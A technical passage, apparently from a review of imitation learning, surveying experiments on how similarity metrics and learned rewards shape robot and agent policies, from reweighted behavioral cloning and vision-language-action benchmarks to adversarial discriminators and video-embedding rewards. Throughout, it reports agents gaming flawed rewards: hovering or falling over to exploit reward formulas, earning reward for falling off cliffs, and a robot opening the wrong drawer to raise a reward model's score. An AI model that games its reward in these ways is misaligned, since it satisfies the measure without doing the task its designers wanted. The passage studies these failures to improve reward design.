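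The results without the speed are harder to attribute to priorities, because the reweighted policy had a lower error even by the equally weighted measure, including on the training data. Training with equal weights had failed to find a policy that was better by its own measure, so part of the benefit of reweighting came from making a good policy easier to learn.

The designer still has to choose the weights. In the hour of driving above, counting each of the 48 changes of action four times is enough to rank the careful driver above the repeating policy. Wen and colleagues found that cars sometimes couldn't stay in their lane when key frames had too much weight. Success fell from 33% with equal weights to 20% with frames weighted by the rarity of their actions.

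One remedy that Spencer and colleagues propose is to reweight the loss, multiplying it in each recorded situation by how much more often the agent gets into that situation than the demonstrator did. This corrects for the mismatch in data, provided that the demonstrator visited the situation at least occasionally and the designer has a simulator to measure the agent's visits. But the agent cannot learn to recover from a skid through reweighting if no recording shows how. The experiments support both explanations, and which remedy works depends on whether the recordings contain the decisive moments.

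### Large robot policies

Most of these experiments used small networks trained for a single task. Researchers now run similar tests on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the scene or the instruction at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

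| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Background textures | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| Reworded instruction | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Objects added or moved | 77% | 70% | 34% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37% | 7% | 50% |
| Camera position | 60% | 16% | 4% |

Fei and colleagues found that the fairly small drop for reworded instructions was not a sign of good language understanding. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce in a scene where models had learned to pick up alphabet soup, the models tended to pick up the soup, and success on such changed requests fell almost to zero.

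Other models depend heavily on the wording. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that paraphrased instructions reduced the success of π0.5, a successor to π0, by 64% on two-armed tasks, and random words reduced it by 91%. The success of ACT, a smaller policy, barely changed, and *Colosseum V2* suggests that ACT ignores the instruction. *RobustVLA* (2025) also reports that its baseline models are highly sensitive to synonyms and word order. A policy may pass a rewording test because it understood the instruction or because it ignored it, so the test reveals little unless researchers also change the requested task.

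Scores have improved since LIBERO-Plus appeared. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports success rates of 90.5% at the benchmark's easiest level and 56.3% at its hardest. *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeds in about 54% of the hardest cases with extreme lighting and 56% of those with unfamiliar table textures.

### When the familiar motion is wrong

A robot needs to act differently when two objects are swapped, but not when the tablecloth is new. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that the performance of models with over 90% success on the standard tasks nearly collapsed when objects changed places or the task changed slightly. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on π0.5 and another model, GR00T-N1.7, after correcting how the benchmark delivers instructions. Both models did better when the familiar action remained valid than when it didn't. Changes that required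 a different action lowered success rates by at least 42 percentage points in every group of tasks.

Chen and colleagues then examined what π0.5 did in 381 attempts under altered conditions. In 69% it performed a familiar behavior, which was the original task, another task from training, or a mixture. In 27% it did what the new situation required or came close, and in 4% its movements became incoherent.

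In nine attempts, the researchers swapped two objects and then also shifted them. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach for the shift, but it reached for the object in the target's old place instead of the one named in the instruction. It had learned to reach accurately rather than replay a recorded path, but it had not learned to choose the right object.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes these failures, in which the instruction triggers a familiar motion whatever the scene, from cases where a model ignores the instruction and does a familiar task that the scene triggers. Which pattern a policy learns depends on what predicted the action in its demonstrations. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives direct evidence of the scene's influence. All the models tested followed new instructions better after the researchers removed the objects used in the trained tasks.

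*APT* (2026) derives how little the loss penalizes a policy for ignoring instructions. Write $v$ for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action and $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about one thing once others are known. Then

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is how much the instruction can reduce the best achievable log loss, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given only the scene. Suppose 99% of training scenes each come with only one instruction, and the other 1% come with either of two, equally often. Ignoring the instruction then raises the best achievable log loss by at most 0.007 nats on average, even if the robot does the wrong task half the time in the ambiguous scenes.

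### Changing the demonstrations or the training

By the same inequality, collecting scenes with several possible instructions should help, because a policy that ignores the instruction then has a higher loss. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained π0 on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and another instruction filmed from a second viewpoint. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first. They argue that large robot datasets encourage such shortcuts because these datasets combine many narrow collections that hardly overlap. Editing existing recordings to make them more varied and the collections more alike reduced shortcut learning in simulation and on real robots.

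Chen and colleagues tested the contributions of data and training procedure separately. They made mirrored or shifted copies of existing demonstrations, so that the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. They also trained the policy on each original and its altered copy in the same update. Together, these changes raised π0.5's average success on swapped objects from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, and pairing them with the originals added 2 to 5 points on three of the four groups of tasks.

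Varied scenes alone were not enough. In an early version, the researchers mirrored some scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the policy couldn't tell which movement a scene required. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in both cases, the full method raised the number of successes with objects in new positions from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts.

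On another benchmark, CALVIN, the recordings already contained suitable pairs. Training on the pairs together raised the completion of five-task sequences from 58% to 76% without new demonstrations. As in the 2021 driving result, a change to training got more out of the same recordings. But the pairing keeps the standard loss on each example, so Chen and colleagues' experiments don't show what a different similarity metric would have done.

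*LangForce* (2026) changes the training objective. It compares the actions the policy predicts with and without the instruction, and rewards the policy for using the information the instruction adds. It improved on standard training in ambiguous and unfamiliar scenes, which suggests that changing the objective, and not only the data, can help these models too.

A designer can also change what the policy sees. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) adds a module that picks out the objects relevant to the instruction. With it, π0 succeeded at least 80% of the time against every background tested, while the unmodified models got substantially worse. *RageVLA* (2026) gives its policy an explicit list of the objects it detects and their positions. When the researchers shuffled the listed positions without changing the scene, success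 fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was using the list rather than replaying a memorized motion. The list is easy to inspect, but if it omits a fragile object, the robot may move its arm without accounting for that object.

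## Experiments on adversarial imitation and what the discriminator notices

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator serves as the similarity metric. The designer doesn't have to list features or set weights, but still decides what inputs the discriminator gets, how powerful it is and how its output becomes a reward. Each of these decisions affects which departures from the demonstration reduce the agent's reward most.

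### One round of training

As before, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a situation and action came from the demonstrator. Each round of GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method, updates the policy toward behavior with a higher reward $r = -\log(1-D)$, which increases with $D$.

If a combination of situation and action makes up a share $q$ of the demonstrator's steps and a share $p$ of the agent's, the best possible discriminator outputs $D = q/(q+p)$ for it. Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians in 4% of steps. If the agent does so in 1%, $D$ is 0.8 and the agent's reward for each of those steps is 1.61. If the agent does so in 16%, $D$ is 0.2 and the reward drops to 0.22. The agent therefore gets the most reward for things it does too rarely, which moves it toward the demonstrator's frequencies. The discriminator is trained to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D] +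 \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)]$, and the policy to minimize it. With the best discriminator, this quantity equals $2\,\mathrm{JS}(q,p) - 2\log 2$, so the policy ends up minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

A perfect discriminator would be of little use in practice. Ho and Ermon point out that with limited recordings, exact matching would keep the agent out of every situation the recordings lack. A discriminator powerful enough to memorize the recordings has much the same effect, because it gives a low score to everything new, including competent behavior. A useful discriminator has to treat some new situations as equivalent to recorded ones. Which ones it treats this way depends on its inputs, its size and the limits the designer puts on its training.

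Adversarial imitation worked well when the discriminator received compact measurements of a simulated robot's body. On a humanoid, Ho and Ermon's agents matched the demonstrator at every number of recordings tested, while agents trained by behavioral cloning never got above 60% of its performance. Camera images contain many more details that can distinguish the agent from the demonstrator.

### A hundred memorized tables

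Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to lift and stack blocks from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. In one version of the task of lifting a red block, two irrelevant blocks were also on the table, and the robots mostly failed. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the agent from any other starting arrangement, however well the agent lifted the red block.

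Żołna and colleagues explain why this problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, the agent's clumsy movements distinguish it from the demonstrator. Once it moves well, only irrelevant details distinguish the two, and those details come to dominate the reward. If the agent can influence such a detail, it may pursue it, like the player that chases stars in Christiano's video game. A robot can't influence where the blocks start, so when the discriminator relies on their starting positions, the reward no longer depends much on how the robot lifts.

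To check this explanation, the researchers started the agent's training attempts from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the agent. The agent then did much better, even when tested with new positions. The researchers also tested the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations. It scored the demonstrations from training near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified the new human demonstrations as the robot's.

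To keep the discriminator from relying on irrelevant differences, TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each attempt. Neither the person nor the robot has done much by then, so any difference between them should be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these early frames correctly, training pushes it to do worse on them.

The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training. Robots could earn up to 200 points, one for each step at which the task was complete. In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped, rotated and recolored the images.

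| Task | Discriminator | Altered images | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Standard | 165 | 115 |
| Lift a block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks present | Standard | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks present | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With extra blocks on the table, TRAIL made a very large difference, but only when combined with the altered images. A cruder discriminator that could use only a fixed, random summary of each image also helped. Memorizing the positions was harder, and the robots did reasonably well, though not as well as with TRAIL.

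TRAIL requires choosing frames in which no difference between the expert and the agent should count, but it doesn't require naming the irrelevant details. Performance gradually declined when the chosen set extended beyond the first 20 frames, presumably because later frames already show some of the skill.

### Restraining the discriminator

Designers often restrain a discriminator in more general ways, for example by limiting how sharply its output can change. Żołna and colleagues argue that such limits can't solve their problem, because the discriminator must be able to locate the red block and can then locate the other blocks too.

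Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, instead penalize cues whose connection with the demonstrator varies between settings, such as recordings of different demonstrators. On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised GAIL's average reward from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrator's 4,304, although results varied widely between runs. On their simpler navigation task, the penalty helped in only 16 of the 32 comparisons they report, although they describe the benefit as consistent.

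Researchers can also examine what a discriminator has learned. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) did this in *KlaskTron-IL* for a robot that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which players hit a ball with pegs they move using magnets under the board. They took recorded moments of expert play, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and noted the discriminator's output. The output fell steadily as the distance grew, so staying close to the ball counted as resembling the expert. But it ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the trained agent played passively near the center of the board.

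Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have relied on speed instead. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second, while the agent's were at its limit of 1.0 in almost every step. However, the discriminator was right only 55 to 60% of the time during training, so it apparently made little use of even this large difference. The researchers had paused its training whenever it recognized the agent too reliably, which keeps training stable but can leave an obvious difference almost unpenalized.

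### Rewards for staying alive

The formula that turns $D$ into a reward can also favor some behavior regardless of the demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so an agent can add to its total reward by continuing, however little it resembles the demonstrator. Another common formula, $\log D$, is never positive, so every additional step lowers the total, however closely the agent resembles the demonstrator. A third, the log-ratio $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative.

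Suppose one robot reaches a block in 20 steps, which ends the attempt, while another hovers near the block for 200 steps. In another task, one robot walks clumsily for 200 steps and another falls over after 20, which also ends the attempt. The table shows their total rewards if $D$ stays constant throughout each attempt.

| Attempt | Steps | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
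| Reaches the block | 20 | 0.8 | 32 | -4 | 28 |
| Hovers near the block | 200 | 0.3 | 71 | -241 | -169 |
| Walks clumsily | 200 | 0.3 | 71 | -241 | -169 |
| Falls over | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | -46 | -44 |

An agent earns more by hovering than by reaching the block when the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, and more by falling over than by walking when it is $\log D$. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these survival bias and termination bias, and argues that reward formulas that can be positive or negative avoid them. The log-ratio ranks reaching the block above hovering, but it still rewards falling over more than walking. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent can avoid further negative rewards by ending the attempt.

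A perfect discriminator doesn't remove the bias. In Kostrikov and colleagues' smallest example, the demonstrator moves from a first position to a second and then to the goal. The agent follows the same route but goes back to the first position once before finishing. Under $-\log(1-D)$, it gets no reward for the backward step but collects the reward for the first move twice. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the agent receives a total of 2.44 with the detour and 1.78 by the direct route.

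Survival bias in the reward can also look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so a simulated hopping robot earned the same reward for every step until it fell. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, which was higher than the score of a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

Kostrikov and colleagues have the discriminator score endings as well. After an attempt ends, the training data record the agent as staying in a special "finished" situation, with a learned reward like any other. If the demonstrator usually finishes sooner than the agent, being finished is typical of the demonstrator and earns a higher reward. They tested this with 600 human demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for blocks or pushing them. With $-\log(1-D)$ and no reward for endings, the agent failed completely, while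 an agent trained with their full method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

### Human and synthetic demonstrators

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. In some of these tasks, better agents last longer because they don't fall over or drop anything. On those tasks, the reward formula $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the others when the discriminator didn't score the ends of episodes, but lost this advantage when it did. This suggests that much of the apparent imitation had come from survival bias.

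The best formula also depended on the demonstrator. The log-ratio did best when the demonstrators were trained agents, and $-\log(1-D)$ did best when they were people. If the discriminator is perfect and all attempts have the same length, the log-ratio minimizes reverse KL, which can be infinite, while $-\log(1-D)$ minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed $\log 2$.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps because exact copying was impossible. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished opening a door or hammering a nail, while the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. A bounded penalty keeps these differences from dominating. This explanation fits the theory, in which the choice of divergence matters when no policy can match the demonstrator, but only two of the tasks had human demonstrations.

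The study also included a reward formula that Ghasemipour and colleagues designed to minimize forward KL. It did much worse than the others, and Orsini and colleagues attribute this mainly to an exponential term that can make rewards extremely large. A formula can therefore correspond to a sensible divergence but still be hard to train with.

Human demonstrations also required a discriminator with a smaller network, slower learning and stronger regularization. Agents that learned from people did better when the discriminator received only the situations, whereas agents that learned from most synthetic demonstrators did better when it also received the actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the agent often had to make the same movement as the person at a different speed, so the actions revealed differences that the agent couldn't avoid.

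Whether and how the researchers rescaled the inputs often mattered more than the reward formula. Rescaling each measurement to a standard average and spread could greatly improve or harm performance, depending on the task. Rescaling changes how much each measurement counts, as the choice between degrees and radians does, but the effect is harder to predict because the discriminator also learns its own weights.

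Researchers often test imitation methods only with synthetic demonstrators, which are easier to obtain. Orsini and colleagues warn that this can favor methods that perform poorly when learning from human demonstrations.

### A reward formula found by search

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for a better formula. The model combined and altered existing ones, and the researchers trained agents with 200 candidates, repeatedly keeping those whose behavior came closest to the expert's. With $x$ for the log-ratio, the winner was

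$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1] = \frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2}.$$

This formula gives almost no reward for behavior that is clearly the agent's. When $D$ is 0.1, the reward is 0.001, compared with 0.105 for $-\log(1-D)$. In the earlier examples, reaching the block would earn 15 points and hovering 9, while walking would earn 9 and falling over almost none, so the better behavior earns more in both cases. But the reward is still never negative, and hovering for more than about 320 steps would again earn more than reaching the block.

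On a miniature version of Space Invaders, the game used for the search, the new formula scored 12.5% higher than GAIL's. It also did better on other games and had a higher average score on simulated robots. But its advantage depended on how the researchers regularized the discriminator. It beat GAIL's formula with three of the five approaches and lost with the other two. All the demonstrators were trained agents, so Orsini and colleagues' warning applies to these results.

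Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't correspond to a valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees. Their search also relied on a similarity metric that people chose. It ranked candidate formulas by the Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport, between the agent's behavior and the expert's, so any difference that this distance doesn't capture didn't affect which formula was selected.

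### Accurate discriminators and unsuccessful robots

A discriminator can be very accurate without helping the agent learn the task. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model to put an object on a plate by imitating recordings of a more capable model. In an early version, the discriminator's accuracy quickly approached 99.8%, but the student succeeded in 25.4% of attempts, compared with 26.2% at the start. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy was 70 to 80% made little difference.

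Zhu and Wang then limited the discriminator's input to the positions of eight joints, and also changed the reward formula and regularization. The success rate was still 26.2%. They later reached 68.8% with the same discriminator recipe and a policy learning rate 25 times higher, and 76.6% after further training that used each batch of attempts four times. The runs also differed in length, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. But the results show that a good enough discriminator can seem useless if the policy learns too slowly from the discriminator's rewards.

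The joint positions don't include the object, so the discriminator can't detect whether it is on the plate. In one attempt, the student put the object on the plate and then took it away again. The best version succeeded at some point in 76.6% of attempts, but the object was still in place at the end in only 58.6%. The missing input may not be the main reason for this gap, because the more capable model had a similar one (93.8% and 77.3%).

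Other researchers limit the discriminator's influence. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026), Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues warn that adversarial training can make an agent follow the demonstrator's path even when it doesn't suit the agent's current situation, so they first train the agent another way and then add only a short adversarial stage. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) applies adversarial training to language models and counts the discriminator's score only when an answer passes a separate check, so a wrong answer can't earn a reward by sounding human.

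## Experiments on rewards from image and video embeddings

Embedding-based rewards usually take their similarity metric from a pretrained encoder, whereas adversarial imitation learns its metric during training. Most of these embedding-based rewards compare the robot's current view with an image of the goal, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026). Encoders that learn from demonstration videos are mostly trained to estimate how many frames separate an image from the goal, so an image counts as close to the goal if the demonstrators usually reached the goal soon afterwards.

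Comparing an attempt with a whole demonstration takes one more step. A program measures the distance between each of the agent's frames and each of the demonstration's, matches the frames, and pays the agent the negative cost of the match:

$$r_i = -\sum_j \mu_{ij}\, c(o_i, o_j^E).$$

Here $o_i$ is the agent's frame $i$, $o_j^E$ is the demonstration's frame $j$, $c$ is the ground cost (often the cosine distance between the frames' embeddings), and $\mu_{ij}$ is how much of frame $i$ is matched to frame $j$. In the optimal transport formulation in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023), for videos of $T$ frames, every row and column of $\mu$ must sum to $1/T$, and the program finds the $\mu$ with the lowest total cost under that constraint. The encoder determines which frames look alike, but whether the agent has to do things in the right order and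 finish them depends on the matching rule.

### Order, pace and completeness

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, use small grid worlds to show that three common matching rules can each reward the wrong attempt. The same problems arise when an agent learns to use a kettle from a recording. Suppose the recording has ten frames: six of filling an opaque kettle at the tap, two of switching it on and two of pouring. The distance between two frames is 0 if they show the same scene and 1 otherwise.

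| Attempt (ten frames) | Optimal transport | Strict time window | Time warping | ORCA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the recording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Switches on for 2 frames, then fills for 6, then pours for 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fills for 2, switches on for 2, pours for 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Stays at the tap for all 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

The first three rules count mismatches, so lower is better, while a higher ORCA reward is better.

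Optimal transport ignores order, so the robot that switches on the kettle before filling it gets a perfect score. In Huey and colleagues' example, an agent that goes around a grid in the wrong direction earns the same reward as one that goes the right way. Optimal transport does compare how long each scene lasts, so the robot that works quickly scores no better than the one that never leaves the tap.

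TemporalOT, a method from 2024, allows matches only between frames at similar times. The strictest version compares frame 1 with frame 1, frame 2 with frame 2, and so on. This penalizes doing steps in the wrong order, but the quick robot now scores worse than the one that stays at the tap. Huey and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent that lingers at each early subgoal and runs out of time outscores one that finishes.

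Dynamic time warping keeps the frames in order but lets either video stretch. It ranks the four attempts sensibly, but it can go wrong when the agent passes through scenes that the recording lacks. Suppose the recording skips the walk from the switch to the cup, and the robot needs four frames for it. Walking to the cup then adds four mismatches, while standing at the switch until the end adds only two, one for each recorded frame of pouring. The robot therefore scores better if it never pours.

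Huey and colleagues' own rule, ORCA, keeps track of how much of the demonstration the agent has covered in order. Let $m_{t,j} = \exp(-\lambda\, c(o_t, o_j^E))$ be how closely the agent's frame $t$ resembles demonstration frame $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage of the first $j$ frames by time $t$ is

$$V_{t,j} = \max\big(V_{t-1,j},\; m_{t,j}\,V_{t,j-1}\big).$$

The first option keeps the coverage the agent already had. The second multiplies the agent's coverage of the earlier frames by how well the agent matches frame $j$ now. If the demonstration has $J$ frames, the reward at time $t$ is $m_{t,J}\,V_{t,J-1}$, so the agent has to cover all the earlier frames and then stay in the final scene. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot that switches on the kettle before filling it earns at most 0.14 per frame, compared with 1 for a robot that pours after doing everything in order.

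ORCA gives the quick robot more than twice the reward of an exact copy of the recording, because the quick robot spends more time in the final scene. This is useful if the demonstrator was merely slow, but it also rewards cutting short a pause that has a purpose, such as letting tea steep. Scenes that fill more frames also count for more. Skipping a two-frame scene multiplies the reward by about 0.14, and skipping a six-frame scene multiplies it by about 0.0025. Every recorded frame is required, so Huey and colleagues warn that the policy will fail if the demonstration includes something the agent can't do, such as Christiano's fast tower.

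### What the matching rules did in practice

Huey and colleagues tested the rules on ten tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with one video per task. They left the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. The score was the number of steps in which the task was complete, divided by the expert's number. Time warping averaged 0.01, optimal transport 0.04, TemporalOT 0.11 and ORCA 0.50. A simple checklist, which moves on to the next frame once the agent is close enough to the current one, averaged 0.16.

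This score favors speed, as ORCA does, because an agent that finishes early spends more steps with the task complete. On one task, ORCA's agent scored 1.25, so it kept the task complete for longer than the expert did. But speed can't explain the whole difference, because many agents trained with the other rules never completed their tasks. ORCA also failed almost completely on two tasks, pushing a small object and putting a basketball through a hoop.

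In a second test, a simulated humanoid had to raise or lower its arms without falling over. TemporalOT's agents held the correct pose for an average of 6.55 steps out of 120, and ORCA's for 43.3. ORCA's agents had spent the first half of their training on TemporalOT's reward, and agents trained only on ORCA's reward averaged 62.9. But on Meta-world videos at their original speed, skipping the training on TemporalOT's reward lowered ORCA's score from 0.57 to 0.33. In a task that required pushing a bottle with a stick, the agent trained only on ORCA's reward pushed the bottle without picking up the stick. Its arm started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for the frames it skipped.

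Whether order matters also depends on how the agent learns. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, compared four rules for assigning rewards on 32 benchmarks. The simplest rewards the agent for being close to any frame of the demonstration, and would give all four kettle attempts a perfect score. Yet it often did about as well as optimal transport when agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded attempts. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the simplest rule scored 87 and optimal transport 66. On another, they scored 83 and 105. Such recordings presumably contain few attempts that get stuck in one familiar scene.

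Agents that learned by trial and error learned little or nothing under rules without a time constraint. In offline learning, time constraints became more important as the number of demonstrations grew. Dong and colleagues' time constraints are based on the assumption that the agent moves at about the expert's speed, which does not hold for Huey and colleagues' altered videos.

### When the encoder misses the object

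No matching rule can make up for an encoder whose output barely reflects the relevant object. In *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024), a robot hand learned from videos of a human hand. One reward applied optimal transport to vectors from a standard image encoder, while another tracked the object's movement. The two rewards worked about equally well for sliding a piece of paper, which filled much of the picture. Opening a music box required a closer camera, and the image-based reward failed because the human and robot hands looked different.

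A third version tracked the object but still failed to give a good reward. It matched the tracked points directly, but the same numbered point could be on different parts of the object in the two videos.

Huey and colleagues had a similar problem with the humanoid. Rewards from standard encoders were so noisy that training failed with every matching rule they used. They therefore trained a network on about 9,000 images to predict the positions of the humanoid's joints, and measured the distance between predicted positions. The comparison then depended only on posture. When the humanoid fell, the images no longer resembled the training images, so the network predicted that it was still upright and the humanoid received a high reward. They had to add a second network that lowered the reward for unfamiliar images, and a separate reward for staying upright.

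On Meta-world, some ORCA agents failed because they followed the general motion of the demonstration without lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the image distance depends more on the robot's arm than on details like this alignment. An arm that fills much of the picture can affect the distance more than a small object does, much as the block of enemies outweighed the single-pixel player in the miniature Atari games.

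Comparing raw pixels is a poor alternative to comparing embeddings for long tasks. *SRPO* (2025), which scores robots by how close their videos are to successful ones in an embedding space, found that pixel-level rewards misjudged progress on tasks with several stages. Measured progress tended to jump only in the last few frames.

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* and identify the main failure in imitation as "a poor ground cost or weak temporal alignment", either of which can make the transport plan produce misleading rewards. They base this judgment on a review of methods and don't count failures or compare performance across papers. They also observe that many papers gain as much from a better representation as from optimal transport, and that the field lacks controlled experiments to separate the two. They advise giving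 the ground cost as much attention as the algorithm that solves the matching problem. One way to improve the ground cost is to tune the encoder to human judgments, as *What Matters to You?* (2023) does.

### High scores for failed attempts

Many visual rewards use vision-language models, which process images and text, to compare the agent's behavior with a written instruction instead of a demonstration. Experiments on these rewards show what can happen when an agent trains on a learned score that is sometimes high for failures, though they don't measure resemblance to a demonstrator.

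An early version of this approach turned the agent's recent behavior and the instruction into vectors and used their cosine similarity as a reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that the similarity often stayed high when they reversed the behavior, cut part of it off or put "do not" in front of the instruction. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

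Across three games, agents with one of two similarity rewards scored 41% and 49% below an agent whose only extra reward was for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent with no extra reward scored 28% below that agent, so the similarity rewards did more harm than good. Huang and colleagues also built artificial rewards with known errors and found that adding small undeserved rewards harmed learning more than removing deserved ones.

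Their remedy rewards the agent only once per instruction, only above a high similarity threshold, and less for instructions that the model recognizes too often. On a navigation game, this raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5. Combining the remedy with the reward for unfamiliar situations gave 57.7, slightly above the 55.5 from that reward alone. In a survival game, however, the best combination scored 13.1, well below the 19.7 from the unfamiliarity reward alone.

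Newer systems use a vision-language model to classify whether the robot has succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used these yes-or-no labels to train a simulated robot to assemble a nut. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled an attempt successful too early, such as when the robot had only picked up the nut.

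Gumbsch and colleagues then used three to ten demonstrations to find a better instruction. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instruction, and the researchers kept each new version that led to more accurate verdicts on labeled clips from the demonstrations. Their objective was

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}.$$

The weight of 0.01 explicitly makes rejecting failures a hundred times as important as recognizing successes. An instruction for which the model always answers "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Once the search found such an instruction, it rarely improved on it, so the researchers ran the search several times and kept the best result. Robots trained on the rewritten instructions learned better in simulation, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot.

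These rewards can also depend on how the instruction is worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models the same robot videos with differently worded instructions. One video of a robot tasked with putting a radish in a pink bowl received opposite scores depending on whether the instruction began with "Pick radish" or "After picking radish". When the researchers reworded actions as goals or goals as actions, the least consistent model gave contradictory verdicts on 61% of the videos. RoboReward-8B, a model trained specifically to score robots, did so on 11%.

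### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that training on such a reward can make a robot both more successful and more likely to act on the wrong object. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained its policy on Robometer, a model that estimates the robot's probability of success from eight video frames. They separately classified each attempt using the simulator's record of the drawers. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer didn't open far enough and the upper drawer opened more than two centimeters beyond its starting position.

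Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. When the researchers trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. With RoboReward-8B, wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points. Luo and colleagues then tested policies from the simulator on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

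| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the starting policy's 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. Successes outscored these 91% of the time, and outscored the 72 wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The average was still 85% because the easy failures were nearly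 five times as common.

Success also rose because a robot can improve its score by replacing useless attempts with either kind of drawer opening. Under the KL penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the best policy reweights each possible attempt $\tau$ according to its reward:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

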